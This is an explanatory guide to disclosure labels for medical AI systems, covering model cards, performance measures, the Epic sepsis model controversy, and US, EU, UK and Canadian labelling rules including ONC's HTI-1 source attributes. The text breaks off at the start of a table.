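# Labels for Medical AI Systems: Disclosing Performance and Training Populations

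## What a label for a medical AI system is and who reads it

A label for a medical AI system is a short standard document about one product, written for the people who choose or use that product. The system is a program that has learned from past patients' records or images to estimate something about a new patient, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or how likely the patient is to develop sepsis, the organ damage that follows an extreme response to infection. On the label, the maker states what the program is for, which patients' data were used to build and test it, how well it performed overall and in different groups of patients, and when not to rely on it.

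A label for a medical AI system states its intended use, meaning the purpose, patients, users and setting for which the maker offers the product. This matters because a model that is accurate may still be harmful when used for another purpose. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The model tested well, and the team that built it meant it to prompt early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. When the question arose whether it could also be used to choose patients for intensive care, nobody could immediately say what harm that might do. The paper cites an earlier model, described by a team at Microsoft Research, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Those patients did well because hospitals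 sent them to intensive care. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to treat less intensively would have taken away the care that made their scores low.

### Papers, manuals and regulators' files

Researchers write a scientific paper for other researchers and describe the model as it was when they tested it. Sendak and colleagues point out that clinicians often use a model without ever seeing its paper, and they call for standard reporting to accompany the model's use. They also want each hospital that adopts a model to issue its own label, with results from its own patients, and to revise the label as the model changes.

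A user manual covers installation, settings, calibration and upkeep and can be as long as needed, while Sendak and colleagues limit the label to one page. US device law counts both as "labelling", which includes all written, printed or graphic material on a device or accompanying it. The next section covers the resulting duties.

The file that a maker sends to a regulator is much longer than the label. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists what the agency would like to receive: a description of the device and its place in clinical work, a risk assessment, an account of the data and how the developers built the model, test results, and plans for cybersecurity and for monitoring after sale. The public sees a summary of this file. The draft guidance includes a sample summary that contains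 a model card, which is a label in the form of a structured summary.

### Where the idea came from

Sendak and colleagues modelled their label on product information for food, drugs and devices. They also point to "Drug Facts" boxes, standard summaries of what a medicine does and what harm it can cause. Researchers tested these boxes in several randomised trials before Congress recommended that the FDA consider them.

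Machine learning researchers have proposed similar labels for datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the idea from the electronics industry, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The proposed datasheet is a questionnaire with over fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), about why and how the data were collected, what they contain, and which uses suit them. The same review describes the 2018 Dataset Nutrition Label, which focuses on statistics such as the distribution of each variable.

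Mitchell and colleagues proposed the equivalent for a trained model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018; conference version 2019). A model card is a page or two long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its most consequential requirement is that developers break results down by demographic group and by combinations of groups. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), the model card and datasheet papers had each drawn more than 2,000 citations by 2025, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, had adopted the card. Both formats are voluntary. The original proposal's two worked examples, a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector,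 offered little guidance on what a nurse or a surgeon needs, so medical templates had to supply it (see "Choosing a template").

### The readers and their decisions

The clinician at the bedside has the least time to read a label. When an alert appears, the clinician must decide whether to examine the patient, order tests, start treatment or dismiss the alert. Sendak and colleagues wrote for this reader, who needs to know how and when to use the output and, they stress, how and when not to. Their sample label for a sepsis model warns against using it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically. A later section discusses whether clinicians read such warnings.

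A hospital committee decides whether to buy the product, who should receive its alerts, how high a score should trigger one, and whether to keep the product running. Sendak and colleagues compare this committee to the ones that already approve medicines and track their adverse effects. Its members need to judge whether the patients in the maker's tests resemble their own, and for that they need more detail than fits on a bedside page. The FDA draft includes such administrators among a device's users.

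The regulator decides whether the maker may sell the product. Its reviewers work from the full file, and one thing they review is the label, since it is a main way the maker warns users of risks.

Patients may want to know whether software had a part in their care, so that they can ask about it or seek a second opinion. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science* (Brereton, 2023), a review of 21 papers, reports that patients often never learn whether the final decision followed or went against an AI recommendation, and that the literature has not settled whether clinicians must ask for consent. The evidence is thin, since the point about patients rests on a single cited paper, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a related concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by the outputs.

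### What the numbers mean

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis tool on 100 patients, 10 of whom have sepsis. The tool scores each patient and flags everyone whose score passes a threshold. The figures here are invented.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool clears, here 72 of 90, also 80%. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because only ten patients had the condition. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, is about 44% to 97%.

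Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, which is what a clinician wants to know. In the table it is 8 of 26, or 31%. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. In a hospital where 5 patients in 100 have sepsis, the same tool would flag 4 of them and 19 of the other 95, so its positive predictive value would fall to 17% with no change in sensitivity or specificity. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are well, is 72 of 74 in the table, or 97%. A tool that never flagged anyone would score 90%, so 97% is less impressive than it sounds.

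Unlike these four measures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, so if the ill patient has the higher score in 765 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Makers like the measure because it sums up a model in one number, but Sendak and colleagues object that it ignores prevalence and gives a clinician facing an alert "no actionable guidance".

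Calibration is how closely the risks a tool displays match what happens to patients. If the 26 flagged patients had an average displayed risk of 60% but only 31% were ill, the tool would be overstating risk about twofold. Halving every displayed risk would correct most of the error without changing the AUROC, because the patients' ranking would stay the same. Some tools display a score that is not a probability. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn that a score of 60 on the sepsis model they studied does not mean a 60% risk. A label for such a product needs to state that its score is not a probability.

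### Training, tuning and test data

Developers usually divide their records into three sets. They train the model on the training data, then use the tuning data to compare versions and choose settings. They set the test data aside until the model is final, then measure its performance on them. A performance figure from the tuning data overstates how well the model works, because the developers picked the version that did best on those patients.

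AI researchers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model, whereas US device law uses it to mean objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of its intended use. The FDA draft uses the legal definition, from section 820.3(z) of the device quality regulation. Under the draft, makers should not use the word for tuning, and what AI developers call "internal testing" also counts as part of development. Because "validation AUROC 0.91" on a label could refer to a final test or to a step in building the model, "tuning" and "test" are clearer terms. A rule the FDA issued in February 2024 replaces most of the device quality regulation with the international standard ISO 13485 from 2 February 2026, so anyone citing section 820.3(z) should check the current text.

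### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes health record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Its first sepsis model, which Epic developed and checked on 405,000 patient encounters, scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The model's information sheet, in effect a label, listed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In June 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis model on their own hospital's records, covering 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model raised alerts in 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays overall, so its positive predictive value was 12%, or about eight patients to examine for every case found.

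Epic disputed the result. Its representative told Fierce Healthcare, in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. The threshold affects the 12% but not the AUROC, and a higher threshold would have lowered the sensitivity further. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers stressed that these were only 7% of all cases, while Epic, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, presented them as patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

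Most of the gap came from definitions. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after that moment. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), supports the point about timing, because the model looked accurate on predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. A committee given only the range 0.76 to 0.83 could not have seen any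 of this, so the definition of the condition and the moment of prediction belong beside the figure. The researchers also complained about access, writing of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that its customers could see the formula and the accuracy data on its customer website.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of a regression formula with fixed weights, lets each hospital train the model on its own records, and adopts Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ dysfunction with suspected infection.

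Results from outside tests are now much closer to the company's own. Epic reports an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%. The score needed to reach that 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so no single threshold on a label would suit every hospital. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded 10% to 30% of septic encounters, depending on the site.

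Because clinicians at those sites could see the alerts, the alerts may have inflated the measured accuracy by prompting some of the cultures and antibiotics that define a Sepsis-3 case. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the alerts. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance.

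Whether a study counts hospital stays or individual predictions matters even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used 31,951 hospital stays to test the version of the model without local training. When they counted each stay once, by its highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for each true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a clinician sees them, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

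Version numbers also matter on a label. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still running the first.

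## What device law requires a label to say

The maker of an AI medical device sold in the United States must give users directions good enough for safe use. No general rule of US device law requires the maker to describe the training data or to report performance separately for subgroups such as women, older patients or patients scanned on a particular machine. FDA recommends both in draft guidance from January 2025, which it has not made final. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires both, but only "when appropriate", and it will not apply to most medical devices before August 2027. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Canada have published advisory principles.

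### Labelling and directions for use in the United States

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a model card is labelling, like the manual, because the term includes matter "accompanying such article". The Act uses "label" only for the text on the immediate container, which downloaded software hardly has. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court treated leaflets as accompanying a product, although the seller had shipped them separately, because they explained it. By that reasoning, a card on the maker's website that tells customers how to use the product is probably labelling too, and an untrue statement there can have the same legal consequences as one in the manual (see "Enforcing disclosure").

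Section 502(f) of the Act requires adequate directions for use, which 21 CFR 801.5 defines as directions a layperson can follow to use the device safely and for its intended purposes. Most AI devices are for clinicians, and for prescription devices 21 CFR 801.109 instead requires enough information for a licensed practitioner to do so, including the indications, the method of use and any relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions. Neither regulation mentions training data, AUROC or patient subgroups.

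FDA closes the gap by interpretation, suggesting in the draft guidance that a maker could meet the duty by giving clear information about the model, its performance and how it fits into the device. FDA reasons that users who know what data a model was trained on can better judge how the device should perform and what might impair its performance. But it presents this disclosure as only "one way" to comply. A maker that does not describe its training data does not break the rule by that omission alone, and FDA would presumably have to argue that practitioners could not use the particular device safely without the information.

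Makers must include the proposed labelling in a 510(k) submission, which shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and in an application for premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices. FDA can ask for further information during its review, which gives it some leverage over disclosures that no regulation mentions. Where the rules on unique device identifiers apply, the labelling must include the identifier, and a new version or model needs a new one. Makers of in vitro diagnostics, which test samples such as blood, must also meet a separate labelling rule, 21 CFR 809.10.

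The most specific binding rules each cover one type of device. For devices in class II, the middle tier of risk, FDA can set "special controls", which are conditions that every product of that type must meet. The controls for medical image analysers, software that marks suspicious areas on scans, date from 2020 and are in 21 CFR 892.2070. The software's labelling must cover the patient population, the intended users, the inputs and outputs, the compatible imaging hardware and the situations in which the software may fail, including its use in certain subpopulations. It must also summarise the performance testing, describe the dataset used and break down the results by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. US law therefore already requires much of what a model card contains for these products, but the requirement covers test data, not training data.

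FDA continues to add regulations for specific device types. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the agency published two final orders on 30 November that put special controls into the Code of Federal Regulations. One covers software that predicts how tissue responds after ablation, the deliberate destruction of diseased tissue. The other covers software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule. FDA had first classified both types in December 2023. Anyone writing a label for a class II product should read the regulation for its device type before any general guidance.

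### Which software counts as a device

These duties apply only to devices, and Congress took some clinical software out of that category in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The exemption covers software for health professionals. Decision support for patients or caregivers remains a device. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
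- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results, or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

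FDA published its interpretation of these conditions in 2022. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026, then issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. This version is final but, like the draft on AI devices, nonbinding.

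The condition on images and signals means that device law covers most of the best-known medical AI. Software is a device if it looks for nodules on a CT scan, measures an electrocardiogram, finds mutations in a genetic sequence or analyses an ordinary photograph for a medical purpose. FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, so using a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor disqualifies software from the exemption. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information and does not, though FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. A tool that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings can avoid regulation, but one that produces the findings from the scan cannot.

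The guidance is looser than the 2022 version on software that gives one answer instead of a list of options. FDA still holds that a specific diagnostic or treatment output goes beyond "supporting" a professional. But when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements. The statutory exemption is unchanged, and a later version of the guidance could withdraw this policy.

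A small change in intended use can determine whether FDA regulates a product. In one of FDA's examples, the agency would not regulate software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, it would not regulate software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant for use in planning, but would regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to prompt urgent care.

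FDA considers time pressure because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. A clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision has little chance to check the software's reasoning, so FDA does not accept that software for such decisions allows independent review. A sepsis alert that calls for prompt treatment would seem to fail this requirement, even if it uses only vital signs and laboratory results from the health record.

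Exempt software also needs a kind of label, because its maker has to show that professionals can review the basis for its recommendations. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the required inputs and the quality those inputs need. It should also explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, even if the algorithm is proprietary. The description of the data should include details such as disease, collection site, sex and ethnicity, so that professionals can judge whether the data represent their own patients. The validation results should show where performance is untested or highly variable. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values when it runs.

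One example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease, based on the patient's age and daily step count. The software shows the clinician how many days of step data are missing and compares the patient with similar people in the underlying database. FDA also warns against overloading readers, and suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available. Makers may use other approaches if professionals can still review the basis for the software's advice.

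The list overlaps heavily with what FDA recommends for devices, so designing a product to be exempt does little to reduce what its maker has to disclose. The maker does avoid FDA's review before sale, including the routine check on whether the description is accurate and complete.

### What FDA's draft guidance recommends for device labels

In the January 2025 draft, FDA recommends labelling contents for products that remain devices. The agency asks for a format and reading level suited to the intended user, so that people can find important information quickly. Every item below is a "should", which in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, not a requirement.

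The labelling starts with a statement that the device uses AI and an explanation of how the AI serves the intended use. The maker then describes the inputs. If the software reads X-rays, for example, the labelling lists the compatible machines or their specifications and the acceptable ways of taking the image. If a missing input could stop the device from producing a result, the labelling explains the effect of losing it. The labelling also describes the steps users must take to prepare the data and the skill those steps require.

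Under the draft, the maker explains what the output means and how to use it. The maker also states the intended degree of automation, so that the clinician knows whether the device advises, prioritises or acts. The draft also calls for a high-level description of the model's architecture and development methods, which will mean less to most bedside readers than the other items.

For the development data, which is used to train and tune the model, FDA lists the sources, study sites, sample size, demographic distributions, and the criteria or expertise behind the reference standard (the diagnosis that developers treated as correct). For the test data, FDA lists the sources, sites, sample size, reference standard, study design, and main endpoints with the performance criteria the maker set in advance. FDA names demographic distributions only for the development data, but a careful maker will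 also give them for the test data, because subgroup results are hard to judge without knowing how many patients each group contained. The section "Describing the training data and the patients in it" covers how to write these descriptions.

Makers should report confidence intervals with whichever performance measures they choose. FDA gives AUROC, sensitivity and specificity, predictive values, likelihood ratios and counts of correct and incorrect results as examples. The labelling should also explain performance across important subgroups, defined by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity, by geographic site and by the equipment that collected the data. If a device has several operating points, the thresholds at which it can flag a patient, the maker should report overall performance and, where applicable, subgroup performance at each one. For a product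 such as the second Epic sepsis model, which needed different thresholds at different sites, this would give a hospital much more useful information than a single AUROC.

If hospitals can change the threshold, the labelling should explain when a different setting is appropriate and how clinicians can tell which one is active. Installation instructions should define terms that the hospital and the maker may understand differently. FDA gives the example of a "sex" field, where a health system may record sex at birth while the maker's data contain self-reported sex. If safe use depends on the hospital monitoring the device, the labelling should describe the monitoring tools and how to use them.

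In the section on limitations, FDA asks for all known limitations, including those too minor for a formal warning. For example, if the training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, FDA thinks users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form as a diagnosis.

Patients and caregivers count as users if they operate the device, interpret its result or make decisions based on it, even when a clinician is the main operator. If a device is intended for them, its maker should supply material at a suitable reading level that covers the instructions, indication, intended use, risks and limitations, or explain to FDA how patients will manage without it.

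FDA's list would have closed the larger gap in disclosure about the first Epic sepsis model, because a description of the reference standard would have shown that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. Disclosure of the moment of prediction is less certain, since FDA does not list it by name. The nearest items are "repeated measurements", given as an example of study design, and the general request to explain how to use the output. Label writers should therefore state the timing of predictions if their product scores patients repeatedly.

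FDA does not require a model card. The draft describes the format as a helpful way to organise the information, and its appendices contain a template (see "Choosing a template") and a completed example. A maker can put the same facts in a manual if the manual meets the general labelling rules.

FDA published the draft on 7 January 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. For fiscal 2026 it placed the final version on its B-list, the documents it publishes if resources permit. On 1 October 2026 it moved the final version up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*) and invited comments on the priority list until 30 November. FDA is handling generative AI separately. It released a discussion paper in August (FDA, 2026) and plans a draft guidance. Until the AI device guidance is final,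 a maker can treat the draft's list of label contents as a good indication of what reviewers want to see, but cannot describe its label as meeting an FDA standard.

### The 2021 argument over training data

The items in the draft had been disputed for some years. In its January 2021 action plan for AI devices, FDA promised more transparency for users, and in October it held a virtual public workshop on the subject. One idea under discussion was a label like the nutrition facts panel on food. Fifteen groups sent written comments afterwards, and *Industry, clinician groups have different wish lists for AI/ML-enabled device labels* (Schneider, 2021) describes how their views differed.

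Groups of clinicians wanted more data on the label but differed on which data. The American College of Radiology asked for details of the test data: patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, the number of facilities, the make and model of the scanners, and the source of the correct diagnoses. It also suggested a public database that users could search. The American College of Surgeons asked about training data. Its executive director, David Hoyt, warned that a device trained on data from patients unlike a physician's own could produce seriously inaccurate results. The surgeons also recognised that full detail would confuse some readers, so they proposed two kinds of label for users with different levels of expertise.

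Industry groups supported transparency but opposed new rules requiring it. Patrick Hope of the Medical Imaging and Technology Alliance, a trade association, wrote that labelling does not generally include "detailed product design characteristics or proprietary development information". Ralph Hall, an adviser to the Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Coalition, argued that extra regulation should depend on a product's risks and benefits, not merely on its use of AI. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, considered the existing labelling framework sufficient. It accepted a core set of information, which could include performance data, limits of use and the device's place in clinical work, but rejected a single mandatory format, arguing that makers evaluate diagnostic and therapeutic products too differently.

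Much of the disagreement is about whether a description of the training data is safety information or a trade secret. The industry objection is strongest for the model's design and for how a company selected and labelled its data. It is weaker for a table of patients' ages, sexes and hospitals, from which a competitor would learn little about how to build the product. The surgeons' point also has a limit, because a model trained on data that look representative can still perform poorly, and a test on patients like the physician's own is more direct evidence of performance. That favours the radiologists' request if a label has room for only one description.

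The 2025 draft covered most of the content the clinicians had asked for, including the demographics of the development data, the number of sites and the source of the correct diagnoses. It did not require a particular layout, which was closer to AdvaMed's position.

The radiologists raised one problem that a label cannot solve. FDA's system for reporting device failures centres on harm to patients, but a radiologist who notices that the software is wrong usually corrects the reading before any harm occurs, so poor performance can go unreported. The college wanted a separate channel for reporting it, with a registry that other providers and consumers could consult.

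### The European Union

Unlike American law, European device law has no exemption for decision support that a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745), software whose maker intends it for diagnosis, prediction or treatment is generally a device. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies devices) must assess it before sale.

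Annex I, section 23.4 of the regulation requires the instructions for use to state the intended purpose, including indications, contraindications, patient target groups and intended users. They must also give the expected clinical benefits where applicable, the performance characteristics, the residual risks, and the warnings and limitations of use. Instructions for software must include minimum requirements for hardware, networks and IT security. The maker must write the instructions to suit the knowledge and training of the intended users.

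Section 23.4 does not mention training data, and its term "performance characteristics" does not expressly include results by subgroup. A maker that names "adults" as its target group and reports one overall sensitivity may meet the section's wording. A notified body can still ask for more, because the maker must have clinical evidence for the whole population it names.

These duties have applied since 26 May 2021. Some products certified or self-declared under the older directives can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if their makers meet certain conditions and do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. A hospital may therefore still encounter AI software whose instructions follow the older, shorter list.

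The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds requirements specific to AI. It classifies a medical device that is or contains AI as "high-risk" if a notified body must assess the device. Because of Rule 11, this includes most diagnostic software. Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use, written for the deployer, which in medicine is usually the hospital or practice that uses the system.

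Under Article 13 the provider, usually the maker, must state in the instructions the system's intended purpose and the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, with the metrics. The provider must also describe circumstances that could reduce performance or create risks, including foreseeable misuse. The instructions must cover human oversight measures, the system's expected lifetime and maintenance, and any changes the provider had already planned at the time of the first assessment.

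Two adjoining items in Article 13 cover patient groups and data, and both begin "when appropriate". The first calls for the system's performance on the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. The second calls for specifications of the input data, "or any other relevant information" about the training, validation and testing datasets, in light of the intended purpose. A provider could read that "or" as permission to describe only the inputs its software accepts. That reading is open to challenge, because the article also requires complete information that is relevant to deployers, and a hospital comparing its own patients with those in the provider's datasets needs more than input specifications. The wording is still much looser than FDA's recommended list, which includes demographic distributions, sites and sample sizes.

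The AI Act also uses "validation data" to mean data used to evaluate a trained model and tune its settings, a usage FDA wants makers to avoid. A maker that copies a European data description into an American label without changing the term could present tuning results as final test results.

For devices that are high-risk because they need a notified body, these duties start on 2 August 2027 under the 2024 text of the Act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, Article 13 does not yet bind these devices in December 2026. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk in their own right, with a start date of 2 August 2026 in the original text and 2 December 2027 in the Commission's proposal. Makers should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies.

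A second Commission proposal, from December 2025, would go further by moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act's annex for products to which the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Article 13 would then apply to them only through later rules under device law.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and international principles

British and Canadian law require instructions for use but have no equivalent of Article 13. The UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 rest on an older EU directive, which requires the instructions to cover intended performance, side effects and warnings. Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulation instead. In Canada, section 21 of the Medical Devices Regulations requires the label to give the device's purposes, directions for use and any performance specifications a user needs for proper use.

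Both countries rely on advice for what labels say about data and subgroups. In June 2024 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Health Canada and FDA jointly issued principles for devices that use machine learning. *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (MHRA, 2024), the British publication of these principles, builds on ten principles of good machine learning practice from 2021, one of which is that users receive clear, essential information. The regulators define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, is clearly communicated to relevant audiences. Those audiences extend beyond the device's operators to include patients whose care involves the device, administrators and payers.

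The MHRA and its partners recommend describing the training and testing data, performance, known biases and ways the device can fail. They go beyond the EU's wording by asking makers to disclose gaps, such as patient populations that the data do not represent well. A children's hospital that reads "few patients under 18" on a label has a reason to test the product first. The regulators also suggest explaining how a site can run its own acceptance test before using the device.

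The principles also cover when and where information should appear. A buyer may need detailed information before acquiring a device, while a clinician may benefit more from an on-screen warning at a high-risk step or when an unusual input appears. Under the principles, makers should consider notifying users when they update the device or learn something new about it. The regulators offer these as "considerations", with no deadline or penalty, so ignoring them does not in itself break a rule.

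The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that tries to align device rules, adopted its own ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They build on the 2021 set and keep its call for clear, essential information for users. The forum's documents take legal effect only where a national regulator adopts them. Its 2026 draft is also advisory, and it is a weaker basis for a label than the 2025 text because it is not final.

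### Duties by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Item required or recommended | Binding or advisory | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Adequate directions for use; unique device identifier where the identifier rules apply | Binding | In force |
| United States | Contents set for one device type, such as dataset characteristics and sub-analyses for medical image analysers | Binding for that type | 2020 for image analysers; other types vary |
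| United States | Development data with demographics, test data, subgroup performance, limitations, monitoring | Advisory, draft only | 7 January 2025 |
| United States | For exempt decision support, a basis for recommendations that professionals can review | Condition of exemption binding; FDA's list of contents advisory | Statute December 2016; guidance 29 January 2026 |
| European Union | Medical Device Regulation: intended purpose, patient groups, performance, risks, limitations | Binding | 26 May 2021; later for some older products |
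| European Union | AI Act, Article 13: accuracy, oversight and, when appropriate, performance on specific groups and information on data | Binding once it applies | 2 August 2027 in the 2024 text; 2 August 2028 in the Commission's proposal |
| United Kingdom | Instructions for use with intended performance, side effects and warnings (Great Britain) | Binding | In force |
| Canada | Purposes, directions for use and necessary performance specifications | Binding | In force |
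| United Kingdom, Canada and United States | Joint transparency principles, including known gaps in the data | Advisory | 13 June 2024 |
| IMDRF members | Good machine learning practice, including clear, essential information for users | Advisory | January 2025; further draft 2026 |

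## The US rule for predictive tools in health records, and its repeal

Until 28 December 2026, a company that sells certified health record software in the United States must give its customers 31 items of information about each predictive tool it supplies with that software. A predictive tool derives a prediction or recommendation from patterns in training data. Examples are a sepsis alert and a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital soon after discharge. The duty comes from HTI-1, a rule that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), finalised in December 2023. On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised HTI-5, which repeals the duty. From 28 December no federal rule will require a label specifically for these tools, although a tool that is also a medical device must still meet the device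 rules described above.

### Certification of health record software

ONC has certified health record software since 2010. Developers submit their products for testing against criteria for functions such as exchanging patient summaries and keeping data secure, and ONC publishes a list of the products that pass. In June 2025 the list had 707 active certifications, according to the repeal proposal (ONC, 2025). Certification is voluntary, so companies may sell uncertified software.

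Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme that mainly serves older people, has a Promoting Interoperability Program that requires hospitals to use certified software and report on how they use it. Hospitals that fall short lose part of their annual payment increase. A similar program covers physicians. HHS said that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. A new certification criterion therefore affects almost every American hospital, though ONC has no general power to regulate the AI that hospitals use.

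ONC made the label part of a criterion called "decision support interventions". According to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023), this criterion replaced an older one from 1 January 2025 in the "Base EHR" definition, the minimum set of functions for an electronic health record. A vendor of a full record system had to include it to keep Base EHR status.

### Which tools needed a label

HTI-1, which ONC (2024) published on 9 January 2024, defined predictive tools as software that derived relationships from training data and used them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The definition covered both simple regression formulas and neural networks, regardless of risk. FDA's distinction between forecasting an event in the next 24 hours and forecasting one years away did not apply, and a tool could need an HTI-1 label whether or not FDA regulated it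 as a device.

The criterion had separate requirements for "evidence-based" interventions, such as vaccine reminders, which apply a published guideline or study. It required only 13 items of information about each: a citation, the developer, the funder, the release and revision dates, and whether the intervention used each of nine patient characteristics.

For predictive tools, the duty fell on the record software's developer and covered every tool that the developer supplied as part of a certified product. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* guidance, it did not matter who had built the tool. If a record vendor included another company's readmission score in its product, the record vendor had to provide the information. But if a hospital bought the same score directly from that company and connected it to its records, or built its own model, nobody had to provide the information.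 The record software only had to offer fields where the hospital's staff could enter it, along with any extra items they wanted.

### The 31 source attributes

ONC called the items "source attributes". ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces the regulation, which arranges the attributes in nine groups. Developers had to write complete, up-to-date descriptions in plain language, but for 11 of the 31 items they could state that the information was not available.

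| Group | Items | What the developer had to describe | "Not available" permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
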